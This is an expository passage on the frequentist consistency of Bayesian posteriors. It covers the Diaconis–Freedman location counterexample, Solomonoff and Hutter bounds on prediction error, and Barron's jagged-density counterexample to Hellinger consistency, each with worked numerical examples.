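If a density f is at Hellinger distance H > 0 from f0, the test that rejects f0 when R_n(f) exceeds 1 has both error rates at most (1 − H²/2)ⁿ. A result of Lucien Le Cam extends this to sets. If every density in a Hellinger ball is at least d from f0, a single test has both error rates at most e^(−nd²/2) against the whole ball. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* builds on this result.

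Suppose N such balls cover all the densities more than ε from f0. We can then run one test per ball and reject f0 if any test does. The chance of a false rejection is at most N times that of a single test, which is harmless if N is finite. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2019) therefore describes Schwartz's theorem in metric spaces as requiring that finitely many balls of any given radius cover the model. A bounded family with a few parameters usually meets this requirement, but the set of all densities on the unit interval does not.

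In some cases no good test exists, so this is more than a weakness of the covering method. One example is testing the uniform density against all densities that equal 2 on half of two million equal pieces of the unit interval and 0 on the other half. Each of these densities is at H² = 0.586 from the uniform. Anyone who knows which pieces are empty can tell that density from the uniform with a handful of observations, since ten draws from the uniform all miss the empty pieces with probability about 1 in 1,000.

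Suppose we pick one of these densities at random and draw 100 observations from it. Under the uniform, the chance that any two of 100 observations share a piece is about 0.25 percent. When all the pieces are different, the probability density of the data under the random choice is about 0.9975 times its density under the uniform. The total variation distance between the two distributions of the data is therefore below 0.01, so any test that rarely rejects the uniform must also rarely reject a density picked this way. More observations would help against two million pieces, but if a model contains such densities at every level of fineness, some of them will defeat the test at any sample size.

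If a prior has KL support but its posterior is Hellinger inconsistent, the tests that Schwartz's theorem requires must not exist. The posterior can still be consistent without them if the prior gives very little probability to the troublesome densities. Barron and colleagues later replaced the tests with a limit on the prior probability near very rough densities.

### Estimating a location with a flexible prior

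Bayesians could dismiss Freedman's 1963 counterexample because nobody would choose such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman answered in 1986 with a type of prior that S. R. Dalal had proposed for practical use. They applied it to an ordinary problem, estimating an unknown location θ from observations X_i = θ + ε_i, where the errors ε_i are independent draws from an unknown distribution G.

If G were unrestricted, an opposite shift in the errors could cancel any shift in θ, so the learner assumes that G is symmetric about 0. The prior on θ is standard normal, and the prior on G is an independent symmetrised Dirichlet prior. A draw from an ordinary Dirichlet prior is a random distribution made of point masses. Their sizes come from random stick-breaking, and their positions are independent draws from a fixed distribution called the base measure, here a Cauchy distribution. Diaconis and Freedman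 make each draw symmetric by averaging it with its mirror image.

The true location is 0, and the true errors have a density h that is symmetric, infinitely differentiable and zero outside a bounded interval. The density h has three peaks, with the highest at 0. The sample mean and the sample median both converge to 0, but the Bayes estimate, which is the posterior mean of θ, does not. For large n it is close to γ or to −γ, for some γ > 0, each with probability near one half.

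The reason is that, despite the flexible prior, the learner computes the same likelihood for almost every θ as a learner certain of Cauchy errors would. Since h is a density, no two observations are equal, and for almost every θ no two errors X_i − θ are equal or mirror images of each other. The learner must then conclude that each error came from a different lump, and the positions of the lumps are independent Cauchy draws. The exceptions are the midpoints (X_i + X_j)/2, where two errors are mirror images, and each midpoint has positive posterior probability. Diaconis and Freedman chose h so that the midpoints become negligible as the data accumulate.

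With Cauchy errors, the posterior density at θ is roughly proportional to e^(−nL(θ)), where

L(θ) = E₀ ln(1 + (X − θ)²).

Diaconis and Freedman work out the shape of L when X is a or −a with probability one half each, and then smooth this two-point distribution into h. If a is greater than 1, L has a local maximum at 0 and is lowest at ±√(a² − 1). With a = 2, L is ln 5 at the true location and ln 4 at ±1.73. After 100 observations, the posterior density is about five billion times higher near the wrong locations than at 0. This happens because a Cauchy density centred near 1.73 is high at half the observations, and its heavy tails keep it from being very low at the other half, while one centred at 0 is only moderate at all of them.

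Chance determines which of the two wrong locations the learner favors. Each observation at 2 multiplies the odds on 1.73 against −1.73 by about 14, and each observation at −2 divides them by about 14. After 100 observations, one value will typically have appeared about ten more times than the other, which makes the odds more than 10¹¹ to one. But the difference in counts is a symmetric random walk, so it changes sign infinitely often. The learner is nearly certain of one wrong location for a long time, then becomes nearly certain of the other.

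The inconsistency depends on both the base measure and the errors, and it persists if any t-distribution replaces the Cauchy. In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986), the technical companion paper, Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate is consistent if the error density rises to a single peak and then falls. It is also consistent for every symmetric h when the base density is log-concave, as the normal is. In that case L is convex and symmetric, so its minimum is at 0. These cases make the counterexample somewhat less worrying in practice, although statisticians often choose heavy tails to protect against outliers.

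### Weak support without KL support

The prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the truth, because enough small point masses can approximate any distribution in the weak sense. But every draw puts all its probability on countably many points, to which h gives probability 0. The KL divergence of every draw from the truth is therefore infinite, and H² between them is 2, the largest possible value. The prior has no KL support at h, so Schwartz's theorem does not apply.

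Critics objected that h is not really in the support of a Dirichlet prior, since the prior produces only discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman replied that h is in the support by the usual definition, because every open set around it has positive prior probability. They added that a Dirichlet prior gives probability 0 to each particular distribution, so after any failure someone can find a feature that distinguishes the true distribution from those the prior typically produces.

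The second reply is less convincing now, because KL support is a criterion that a statistician can check before seeing any failure. A prior on symmetric densities with KL support at h would have solved the problem, because Schwartz's theorem would then give weak consistency for the distribution of X, and if symmetric distributions converge weakly to h, their centres must converge to 0.

But the objection does not fully explain the failure either. An ordinary Dirichlet prior placed directly on the distribution of the observations, with no location parameter, also has no KL support at any density. Its posterior is still weakly consistent, because the predictive distribution is a weighted average of the base measure and the observed frequencies, and the weight on the base measure shrinks like 1/n. The failure arises only when the learner uses the same prior to separate a location from an unknown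 error distribution.

Doss (1986), who contributed a *Discussion* of the paper to the same issue of the *Annals of Statistics*, had already studied other priors for the location problem. Diaconis and Freedman describe his results as roughly parallel to theirs. They had also found that a simpler prior, which mixes a Dirichlet prior with a point mass on one distribution, can be inconsistent if that distribution has sufficiently long tails. Harold Jeffreys suggested priors of this kind for hypothesis tests.

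Diaconis and Freedman recommended a "what if" check rather than abandoning Bayesian methods. The statistician invents data sets, computes the posterior for each, and considers whether it is a reasonable opinion given those data. Anyone who tried this with data from h would see the posterior swing between two wrong locations and would probably change the prior. Diaconis and Freedman expected similar behaviour in large finite samples when there are many parameters, but they had not measured it. The check is sensible, but it only finds failures that the statistician thinks to simulate.

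### Convergence without KL support

Kleijn and Zhao give an example in which no reasonable prior has KL support, yet the posterior is consistent. In its simplest form, the observations are uniform on an interval [θ, θ + 1] with unknown θ. For any two different values of θ, one interval contains points that the other does not, so the KL divergence is infinite. Every KL neighbourhood of the truth θ₀ therefore contains only θ₀, and a prior with a continuous density gives that point probability 0.

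The posterior is nevertheless easy to compute. The likelihood is 1 if θ lies between the largest observation minus 1 and the smallest observation, and 0 otherwise, so the posterior is the prior restricted to that interval, which contains θ₀. The interval has average length 2/(n + 1), about 0.002 after 1,000 observations. The squared Hellinger distance between two of these uniform densities is twice the difference in θ if their θ values differ by at most 1, so the posterior is Hellinger consistent.

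Schwartz's proof uses KL support only to bound the denominator from below. Here the denominator is the prior probability of that short interval, which falls like 1/n and so eventually exceeds e^(−cn) for every c > 0. With Freedman's die, the prior probability of the candidates near the truth that the data have not ruled out falls roughly like exp(−n^2.4), so the posterior favors the wrong distribution Q.

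KL divergence can be infinite even when every distribution in the model gives every possible observation positive probability. Kleijn and Zhao mention distributions on the integers from 2 upwards with probabilities proportional to 1/(k^a (ln k)²), for a ≥ 1. If the truth is a = 1, the average of ln k is infinite, and so is the KL divergence from the truth to every other member of the family. With a uniform prior on a between 1 and 2, the log-likelihood ratio against any fixed wrong value grows faster than n. The posterior still converges to 1, because values of a very close to 1 have a likelihood not much smaller than the truth's. The posterior's denominator, which is the prior average of the likelihood relative to the truth's, therefore falls only slightly faster than 1/n.

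### Kleijn's weaker conditions

Kleijn and Zhao's main theorem compares bad candidates with other false candidates instead of with the truth. Suppose finitely many sets V₁, …, V_N cover the densities to exclude. For each V_i, the statistician looks for a set B_i with positive prior probability and a power α between 0 and 1 such that

E₀ (p/q)^α ≤ r < 1

for a fixed r, for every q in B_i and every p that is a member of V_i or a mixture of its members. The average of p/q must also stay bounded as q varies over B_i. Because the observations are independent, the average of the whole likelihood ratio raised to the power α is then at most rⁿ, so every p loses exponentially to every q. If the posterior is well defined, which holds whenever the prior gives positive probability to every Hellinger neighbourhood of f0, the posterior leaves all the V_i. With q = f0 and α = 1/2, the quantity on the left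 is the affinity.

In the uniform example, let V contain the values of θ above θ₀ + ε, and let B contain those between θ₀ + ε/2 and θ₀ + ε. Both sets contain only false hypotheses, and the data will eventually rule out each of them. Any observation that rules out a member of B also rules out every member of V, so the ratio p/q is never above 1. Each observation also has probability at least ε of landing where all the densities in V are 0, which makes the ratio 0. The condition therefore holds with r = 1 − ε. The same argument works for values of θ below θ₀ − ε.

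Kleijn and Zhao also show that, when the relevant averages are finite, a suitable α exists exactly when every density in B_i is closer to f0 in KL divergence, by some fixed margin, than the densities in V_i and their mixtures. This suggests that Schwartz chose the right kind of neighbourhood, and that a general theorem ignoring KL divergence is unlikely. Stronger conditions on the model do allow weaker conditions on the prior. For example, suppose that for every radius, finitely many Hellinger balls of that radius cover the model, and that ∫p²/q is bounded over all p in the model and all q in some Hellinger ball around f0. Then the posterior is Hellinger consistent if the prior gives positive probability to every Hellinger neighbourhood of f0.

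Kleijn (2021), in *Frequentist Validity of Bayesian Limits*, proposes a more general replacement called remote contiguity, which also covers data that are not independent. Let B be a set of candidates with positive prior probability, and let P_B be the learner's distribution for the n observations if it were certain that the truth lay in B. The true distribution is remotely contiguous to P_B at a rate a_n if every event whose probability under P_B shrinks faster than a_n also has probability tending to 0 under the truth. If this holds, and there are tests between B and an excluded set V whose error rates, averaged over the prior, shrink faster than a_n, then the posterior probability of V tends to 0 in probability, though not necessarily with probability 1.

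The proof uses the tests to show that a learner who starts from B expects the posterior probability of V to vanish, then uses remote contiguity to transfer this expectation to the real data. KL support guarantees the transfer at some exponential rate. In the uniform example, where B shrinks to the interval from θ₀ to θ₀ + 1/n, the transfer holds at every rate.

This also connects Schwartz's theorem to Doob's. The preprint of Kleijn's paper shows that, under mild conditions on the spaces, tests with vanishing average error always exist, and Doob's theorem follows from them. A guarantee at one particular truth also requires the transfer, which fails at every rate for the priors in Freedman's 1965 proof. It fails because the event that the rolls have already ruled out every candidate near the truth has probability 0 under P_B, while its true probability tends to 1.

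## 1978–2004: how well the Bayesian predictive distribution does

The merging theorem shows that a learner who gives the truth positive prior probability will eventually forecast as well as someone who knows the truth, but it does not show how bad the forecasts may be in the meantime. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of inductive inference, bounded the learner's total prediction error.

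In 1960 Solomonoff proposed a "universal" distribution, in effect a prior over everything a computer program could generate, but for years he could not prove that it predicted well. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalls that the breakthrough came in 1968, when he reviewed a paper by David Willis. Willis had shown that the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one approaches 1 on average, though individual ratios could still be very large or very small. Solomonoff proved a stronger result: the squared differences between the true and estimated probabilities at each step, summed over an infinite sequence, have a finite expected total.

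### Adding up the errors

Let q_i be the learner's predictive density for observation i, given the i − 1 observations before it. The density that the learner gives to the whole record of n observations is the product of these successive predictions. It is also the prior average of the densities that the candidates give to the record. Dividing by the true density of the record gives

I_n = ∫ R_n(f) Π(df) = [q_1(X₁)/f0(X₁)] × … × [q_n(X_n)/f0(X_n)],

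where I_n is the denominator in the formula for the posterior. Now take logarithms, change the sign and average over data from f0. Factor i contributes the expected KL divergence of q_i from f0, so

E₀ KL(f0, q_1) + … + E₀ KL(f0, q_n) = E₀ ln(1/I_n).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the record and the learner's distribution for it. This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence.

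Suppose the true distribution f0 has prior probability w. Since R_n(f0) is always 1, I_n is at least w for any data, so the total on the left is at most ln(1/w) for every n. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL divergence, so the expected values of H²(f0, q_i) also sum to at most ln(1/w).

For example, a learner might start with 2²⁰ equally likely candidates, about a million, of which one is true. Then w is 2⁻²⁰ and ln(1/w) is 13.9. Each step at which H² exceeds 0.01 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 1,386, even if the learner predicts forever. The bound does not determine when these steps occur. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, and is only twice as large for 2⁴⁰ of them, about a trillion.

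For KL divergence, the bound cannot be tightened. With the two coins, I_n is 1/2 + R_n/2 and R_n tends to 0, so the learner's total expected KL error approaches ln 2 (0.693). Most of it comes in the first few hundred tosses, while the learner still gives the wrong coin some probability. The total also approaches the bound for any countable list of distinct distributions for independent data. By Doob's theorem, the posterior probability of the truth, w/I_n, tends to 1, so I_n tends to w and the total approaches ln(1/w). The total of H² is smaller, about half as large for the coins.

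KL divergence is also the measure of error that the Bayesian prediction minimises on average over the prior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a small example in which a different prediction minimises the average H². The data are either all ones, with prior probability 3/4, or all zeros, with prior probability 1/4. The first symbol shows the learner which sequence it is seeing, so only the first prediction contributes any error. The Bayesian learner assigns probability 0.75 to a one, which gives an average H² of 0.451. The minimum is 0.419, reached by assigning probability 0.9.

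### A bound for a single run

A bound on an expected total allows for rare runs with much larger totals. For Hellinger distance, the square-root trick limits them. Write H_i for H(f0, q_i). Given the first i − 1 observations, the average of √(q_i(X_i)/f0(X_i)) is 1 − H_i²/2, which is at most exp(−H_i²/2). Multiplying over all the steps gives

E₀[√I_n × exp(½(H_1² + … + H_n²))] ≤ 1.

Since I_n is at least w, Markov's inequality shows that the total of H² exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reports this bound. In the example with a million candidates, taking c = 10 shows that, with probability at least 99.3 percent, the learner has at most 2,386 steps with H² above 0.01. Applying Markov's inequality directly to the expected number of steps would only show that the probability of exceeding that count is at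 most 58 percent.

KL errors are harder to control in a single run, because one observation can make a log-likelihood ratio very large. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) proved tight high-probability bounds on the total KL error. They also studied upper confidence bounds for the errors, which would help a learner judge whether its current prediction is reliable, since it cannot compute the error without knowing f0.

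### No need for independence

The chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences, so if the observations depend on one another, we only have to replace f0 at each step by the true distribution of the next observation given the past. Hutter's version does not assume that the data are independent or stationary (stationary data have the same statistical behaviour over time). A candidate can be a weather model with seasons and trends, and if it is true, the total KL error is still at most ln(1/w).

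Solomonoff proved his original result for binary sequences and his universal distribution, which gives a computable distribution a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the 1978 bound on the squared differences as ½ K ln 2 and also credits Solomonoff with the chain-rule argument. If the shortest program for the true distribution is 20 bits long, the bound is about 6.9. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the argument to larger alphabets and general priors.

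Solomonoff concluded that the errors must shrink faster than 1/n. This follows from their finite total if the errors decline steadily, but not in general. For example, errors of 1/k² at step 2^k and zero at all other steps have a finite sum but do not shrink faster than 1/n. But he warned that, for most problems, a given version of the universal distribution converges very slowly. The bound explains why, because it is about 347,000 for a distribution that takes a million bits to describe.

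A learner can predict well without identifying the truth. In the earlier example, where observation i is normal with mean θ/2^i, the data never determine θ, but not knowing it makes the predictions only slightly worse. If θ is 1 and the prior is standard normal, the chain rule gives a total expected KL error of 0.144 over the entire infinite sequence, and more than three quarters of that comes from the first prediction.

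A learner with a small total error can still be far off, in relative terms, about the probabilities of rare events. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, considers two candidates for a binary sequence. At step t, the probability of a one is 1/(2t³) under the first and 1/(2t²) under the second. Suppose the first is true and the learner initially considers them equally likely. There is a 45 percent chance that the sequence will never contain a one, in which case the learner's probability for the second candidate stays near 0.44. At step 1,000, the learner's probability of a one is then about 440 times too high. The absolute difference is only about 2 in 10 million, so it adds little to the total error, but the relative error might still matter to an insurer of rare disasters.

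The same paper bounds the loss from acting on the predictions. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next observation, and actions do not affect the data. The learner chooses the action with the smallest expected loss under its predictive distribution. If someone who knows the true distribution would have total expected loss L, the learner's total is higher by at most D + √(4LD + D²), where D is the total expected KL error. With D at its limit of 13.9, the learner's extra loss is at most 28 when L is 0, 250 when L is 1,000, and 7,460 when L is a million, which is less than 1 percent of L. *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values?* (Haussler and Barron, 1992) had earlier analysed Bayesian prediction of two-valued labels.

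### When the truth has no probability of its own

For a prior spread continuously over densities, w is 0 and the bound is infinite. KL support rescues a weaker version of it when the observations are independent draws from f0. Take any δ > 0, and let π be the prior probability of the candidates with KL(f0, f) below δ. Dropping all the other candidates can only reduce I_n. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected value of ln(1/I_n) is then at most ln(1/π) plus the average of nKL(f0, f) over the candidates that remain. The total expected error is therefore at most ln(1/π) + nδ, and the average error per step is at most

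δ + ln(1/π)/n.

If δ is 0.001 and π is one in a million, the average expected KL error over the first 100,000 predictions is at most 0.00114. As n grows, the second term vanishes, and δ can be as small as we like, so the average tends to 0. This result requires no limit on the model's complexity, unlike the tests in Schwartz's theorem for Hellinger neighbourhoods.

In models with finitely many parameters, the total grows only logarithmically. Hutter's 2007 paper gives the formula and credits it to a 1990 paper by Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron. With d parameters, the total is at most (d/2) ln n plus a constant that depends on the prior density at the truth and on how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. For a fair coin and a uniform prior on its heads probability, the bound is about 3.2 after 1,000 tosses, 4.4 after 10,000 and 6.7 after a million, so the average error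 over a million tosses is below 0.00001.

### From the average to every step

Walker (2003), in *On sufficient conditions for Bayesian consistency*, proved that if f0 is in the KL support of the prior, the average of H(f0, q_1), …, H(f0, q_n) for the predictive densities q_i tends to 0 with probability 1, not just in expectation over data sets.

Walker used a martingale, but the inequality for √I_n above also gives a short proof. By Markov's inequality, the quantity inside its expectation exceeds n² with probability at most 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1, for all large n,

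H_1² + … + H_n² ≤ 4 ln n + ln(1/I_n).

Under KL support, the bound in the proof of Schwartz's theorem keeps ln(1/I_n) eventually below cn for every c > 0. Dividing by n shows that the average squared distance tends to 0, so the average distance does too. Walker found that the corresponding result for KL errors needs an extra condition, which keeps the variances of the successive log ratios ln(I_n/I_{n−1}) from growing too fast.

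It follows that the fraction of steps with a Hellinger error above any fixed ε tends to 0. But such steps could still occur infinitely often. Suppose the error were 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all the others. After a million steps there would have been 20 bad predictions and the average error would be 0.00002, but bad predictions would keep occurring. This cannot happen when the truth has positive prior probability, because the sum of the errors is then finite, so the errors tend to 0.

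For a fixed truth, the KL error can grow with more data. If it could not, the gap would close. A learner with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads assigns heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, which is right if the coin is fair. After one toss, that probability is 2/3 or 1/3, and the KL error has risen from 0 to 0.059. The error falls again in this example, but a general proof would have to show that such increases fade out under every prior with KL support.

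In *Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?*, a chapter in a collection of open problems, Barron (1987) asked whether the predictive density, which is the posterior mean, converges to the truth in this sense. Walker (2004), in *Modern Bayesian Asymptotics*, wrote that there were still no refined conditions for the Hellinger consistency of the predictive density, and that KL support came "tantalizingly close" to being enough. He thought a prior would have to be somewhat strange for the averages to converge but not the individual predictions. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement about priors in regular use, not a theorem.

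Someone who only wants a good estimate of f0 can avoid the problem by averaging all the predictive densities q_1, …, q_n. H² is convex in its second argument, so the squared distance from f0 to an average of densities is at most the average of their squared distances from f0. The averaged estimate therefore converges to f0 in Hellinger distance with probability 1 under KL support alone. However, the early, poor predictions stay in the average.

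Lijoi, Prünster and Walker (2004), in *Extending Doob's consistency theorem to nonparametric densities*, proved convergence at every step for a truth drawn at random from the prior. They also showed that the average of the squared distances then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. If the prior gives positive probability to every Hellinger neighbourhood, the set of densities where consistency fails cannot contain a whole neighbourhood. Their claim that it can then fail only at isolated densities is too optimistic. For example, a uniform prior on a coin's heads probability gives probability 0 to the set of rational values, yet every interval contains some of them. Like Doob's theorem, theirs therefore does not settle whether consistency holds at any particular f0.

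### Pólya trees

More is known about some particular priors, such as the Pólya tree, which generates a random distribution on the unit interval by repeated halving. At level k, each interval's probability splits between its two halves in a random proportion drawn from a Beta(a_k, a_k) distribution. The proportion has mean one half and varies less when a_k is larger. If a_k grows too slowly with k, the resulting distribution has no density.

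To guarantee Hellinger consistency of the posterior by their method, Barron and colleagues needed a_k to grow like 8^k. The proportions at the tenth level then have a standard deviation of about 0.00001, so the prior nearly fixes the fine detail of the density. In a chapter that first appeared in 2003 and that he posted online in 2026, Hjort gives a much milder condition for the predictive distribution. The predictive distribution is Hellinger consistent if the sum of 1/√a_k over all levels and the KL divergence of the prior's initial predictive distribution from f0 are both finite. Growth like k^2.5 is fast enough, and the standard deviation at the tenth level is then 0.02, about two thousand times larger.

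Hjort drew this from *On Bayesian consistency* (Walker and Hjort, 2001), which studies posteriors computed from a prior that depends on the data. These modified posteriors are Hellinger consistent under simpler conditions, and for Pólya trees and some other priors they help establish results about the ordinary posterior and its predictions. For these priors, the predictions themselves converge, not only their average over steps.

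### Good predictions from wrong densities

If the posterior is Hellinger consistent, the predictive distribution is too. Let p be the posterior probability of the densities at Hellinger distance more than ε from f0. By convexity, the squared distance from f0 to the predictive density is at most the posterior average of H²(f0, f). Densities within ε contribute at most ε² to this average, and the others at most 2p, since H² never exceeds 2. The squared distance is therefore at most ε² + 2p. Under Hellinger consistency, p tends to 0 with probability 1 for every ε, so the distance does too.

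This is Corollary 1 of Barron and colleagues, with a correction to the proof. Their proof applies the convexity step to H, which is not convex. If the posterior is split equally between f0 and a density that never overlaps it, the average distance from f0 is 0.707, but the predictive density is 0.765 from f0. Using squared distances fixes the proof without changing the result.

The converse fails because wrong densities can average to the true one. The earlier pair, an alternating density and its mirror image, gives good predictions only before the first observation. Each observation from the uniform density falls where one of the two is 0, so the first observation rules out one and leaves the learner certain of the other. The predictions stay good only if there are so many wrong densities that plenty remain after each observation.

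Suppose again that the candidates are the densities that equal 2 on half of two million equal pieces and 0 on the rest, and that the learner initially finds them all equally likely. After 100 observations from the uniform, typically in 100 different pieces, the remaining candidates are those that equal 2 on all of these pieces. Each is still at H² = 0.586 from the truth. Their average is 2 on the 100 occupied pieces, which have a total length of 0.00005, and about 0.99995 elsewhere, so its squared Hellinger distance from the uniform is about 0.00001. The learner therefore predicts the next observation almost perfectly, and far better than any single candidate would, even though it gives no probability to any density near the truth.

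With a fixed number of pieces this cannot last, because enough observations will rule out every candidate. Andrew Barron's 1988 construction avoids the problem by including alternating densities at every level of fineness, so there are always finer ones whose average is close to uniform.

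## 1988: Barron's counterexample to Hellinger consistency

In an unpublished 1988 report, Andrew Barron constructed a learner that predicts well but becomes certain that the truth lies among densities that are in fact far from it. The prior has KL support at the true density, so the posterior is weakly consistent by Schwartz's theorem, but it is not Hellinger consistent. Barron and colleagues published the construction and its proof in 1999.

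### A prior in two halves

The data are uniform on the unit interval, so f0 is 1 everywhere. Half of the prior lies on a family of smooth densities,

f_θ(x) = exp(−θ + √(2θ) Φ⁻¹(x)), with θ between 0 and 1,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If we apply Φ⁻¹ to each observation, uniform data become standard normal, and data from f_θ become normal with mean √(2θ) and variance 1. This half of the prior is therefore a disguised version of a textbook problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution.

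The KL divergence of f_θ from the uniform is θ, and the prior density of θ is proportional to e^(−1/θ). Every interval of θ next to 0 has positive probability, so the prior has KL support at the uniform. But the learner gives probability only 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to densities with KL divergence below 0.1, and about 10⁻⁴⁷ to those with KL divergence below 0.01.

The other half of the prior lies on jagged densities. For each whole number N, we cut the unit interval into 2N² equal pieces and choose half of them. Each choice gives a density that is 2 on the chosen pieces and 0 on the rest. There are 2 such densities for N = 1, 70 for N = 2 and about 9 × 10⁵⁸ for N = 10. The densities for each N equally share a total prior probability of 0.304/N². Every jagged density has squared Hellinger distance H² = 0.586 from the uniform, and KL(uniform ‖ jagged) is infinite.

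### The race between the halves

The posterior odds between the two halves are the ratio of their contributions to ∫R_n(f) Π(df).

For a jagged density, R_n is 2ⁿ if every observation lands where the density is 2, and 0 otherwise. The n observations occupy at most n pieces. If they occupy exactly n, a random half of the pieces includes all of them with probability slightly below 2⁻ⁿ. For N ≥ n this probability is at least three quarters of 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the data. Since the likelihood ratio is then 2ⁿ, each level N ≥ n contributes at least three quarters of its prior probability. Together these levels have prior probability of at least 0.304/n, so the jagged half of the prior contributes at least 0.22/n. Barron and colleagues use a smaller constant, about 0.04, which is enough for the proof.

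For the smooth half, let S be the sum of Φ⁻¹(X_i) over the observations. Then R_n(f_θ) is exp(−nθ + √(2θ) S), and the prior density multiplies this by a constant times e^(−1/θ). The sum 1/θ + nθ is never below 2√n. If S is zero or negative, the smooth half therefore contributes at most

3.4 e^(−2√n).

S is a random walk with symmetric steps, so with probability 1 it is negative infinitely often. At those times the odds on the jagged half are at least 0.065 e^(2√n)/n, which grows without limit. The posterior probability of the jagged half therefore comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, as Barron and colleagues state.

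At n = 100, the jagged half contributes at least 0.0022 if we count only levels 100 and above, and at least 0.0053 if we count all levels. The smooth half's contribution depends on S, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

| S after 100 observations | Contribution of the smooth half | Odds on the jagged half, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 million to 1 |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 117,000 to 1 |
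| 20 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 740 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.0016 | 3 to 1 |

S exceeds 30 in about one sample in 700, so the learner almost always favors the jagged half by this point.

With probability 1, the posterior probability of the jagged half tends to 1, which is a worse failure than one that occurs infinitely often. For any S, √(2θ) S is at most nθ/2 + S²/n, so the smooth half contributes at most 3.4 exp(−√(2n) + S²/n). By the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random walk strays, S²/n eventually stays below 3 ln ln n with probability 1. The bound then falls faster than any power of 1/n, while the jagged half always contributes at least 0.22/n.

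The inconsistency depends on the prior putting little probability near the truth and relatively much on fine patterns. If the learner had a uniform prior on the normal mean √(2θ), the smooth half would contribute about 0.44/√n when S is 0. In a typical sample, the jagged half contributes between 0.5/n and 1/n, so the smooth half's contribution would be larger by the time there are 100 observations, and its lead would usually keep growing. KL support does not restrict how the prior probability near the truth compares with that of the rival distributions.

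### Weakly right and strongly wrong

The data soon rule out any given jagged density. Level 10 has 200 pieces, and a density at that level is ruled out unless every observation so far lies in its 100 chosen pieces. After about 140 observations, the data typically occupy more than 100 pieces, which rules out every density at that level. The posterior mass is then on finer levels, with N roughly the same size as n.

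Weak consistency holds because finer patterns approximate the uniform better in the weak sense. At level 100, with 20,000 pieces, the cumulative distribution of a typical jagged density stays within 0.01 of the uniform's, although H² is still 0.586.

The predictions are good too, because the surviving jagged densities average to nearly the uniform, as those with two million pieces did. After 100 observations, the squared distance between this average and the uniform is typically below 0.01. But a sample from the posterior would consist almost entirely of densities with thousands of gaps, so it would mislead someone who wanted a list of plausible densities.

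### Data tracking

Suppose the first three observations are 0.12, 0.47 and 0.81. At level 2 there are eight pieces, and the observations fall in the first, fourth and seventh. Five of the 70 densities equal 2 on all three pieces, so each of the five gives the data eight times the likelihood that the true density does. The data come from a uniform distribution, but with 70 patterns, some will equal 2 at all three observations wherever they fall. A fourth observation at 0.30 would eliminate four of the five and double the likelihood ratio of the remaining one.

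Walker, Lijoi and Prunster (2005), in *Data tracking and the understanding of Bayesian consistency*, called this phenomenon data tracking and pointed out that consistency at f0 depends on the prior probability of the densities that are weakly close to f0 but far from it in Hellinger distance. Barron and colleagues explain that the phenomenon occurs because too many data sets have their own densities, with substantial prior probability, that jump up near each observation and drop again just beside it. Maximum likelihood estimation over very large families has the same problem, because the best-fitting density can put a spike at every observation. Bayesian inference has some protection because a single spiky density usually has negligible prior probability, but Barron's prior includes so many jagged densities that the total probability of those that fit the data is not negligible.

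Walker had shown in 2004 why wrong densities must combine in this way to keep posterior probability. Let A be the set of densities more than ε from f0 in Hellinger distance, and let q_A be the predictive density of a learner who was certain that the truth lay in A. The square-root argument that limited the prediction errors in a single run also applies here. It shows that if q_A always stays at least some fixed distance from f0, the integral of R_n over A shrinks exponentially. Under KL support, the posterior probability of A then tends to 0. A failure therefore requires densities that are all far from the truth to average back towards it. Barron's jagged densities do this, so the integral of R_n over them shrinks only about as fast as 1/n.

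Barron's 1988 report also contained a positive result, which Xing and Ranneby derived by another route in *Both necessary and sufficient conditions for Bayesian exponential consistency* (2008). If f0 is in the KL support, the posterior probability of a set A falls exponentially fast exactly when, at each sample size, we can cover A with two sets. The first must have exponentially small prior probability. The second must have tests that, with probability 1, reject f0 only finitely often when it is true, and that have an exponentially small probability of failing to reject f0 under each density in the set. The jagged half cannot be covered this way. At sample size n, no test can reliably distinguish the uniform from patterns much finer than level n, and the prior probability of those patterns falls only like 1/n. For the same reason, the prior violates the complexity condition in the consistency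 theorem of Barron and colleagues. It also violates Walker's later square-root condition.

### What has to go wrong

Most research on consistency has looked for conditions that guarantee it. In October 2025, Bariletto and Walker instead asked what must happen for a posterior with KL support to be Hellinger inconsistent. They describe Barron's example as the only known case, and take the lack of others after decades of work as a sign that such failures are pathological.

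They first show that the model is Hellinger consistent at every density it contains except the uniform. Each jagged density individually has positive prior probability, so consistency there follows from Doob's theorem. The model is also consistent at the smooth densities with θ above 0, because these rise above 2 near the right end of the interval and the jagged densities never do. For example, f_θ with θ = 0.5 is above 2 to the right of about 0.88 and gives that region probability 0.42, while a density that never exceeds 2 can give it at most 0.23. The jagged densities therefore cannot approach f_θ even weakly, and by Schwartz's theorem their posterior probability tends to 0 when f_θ is the true density.

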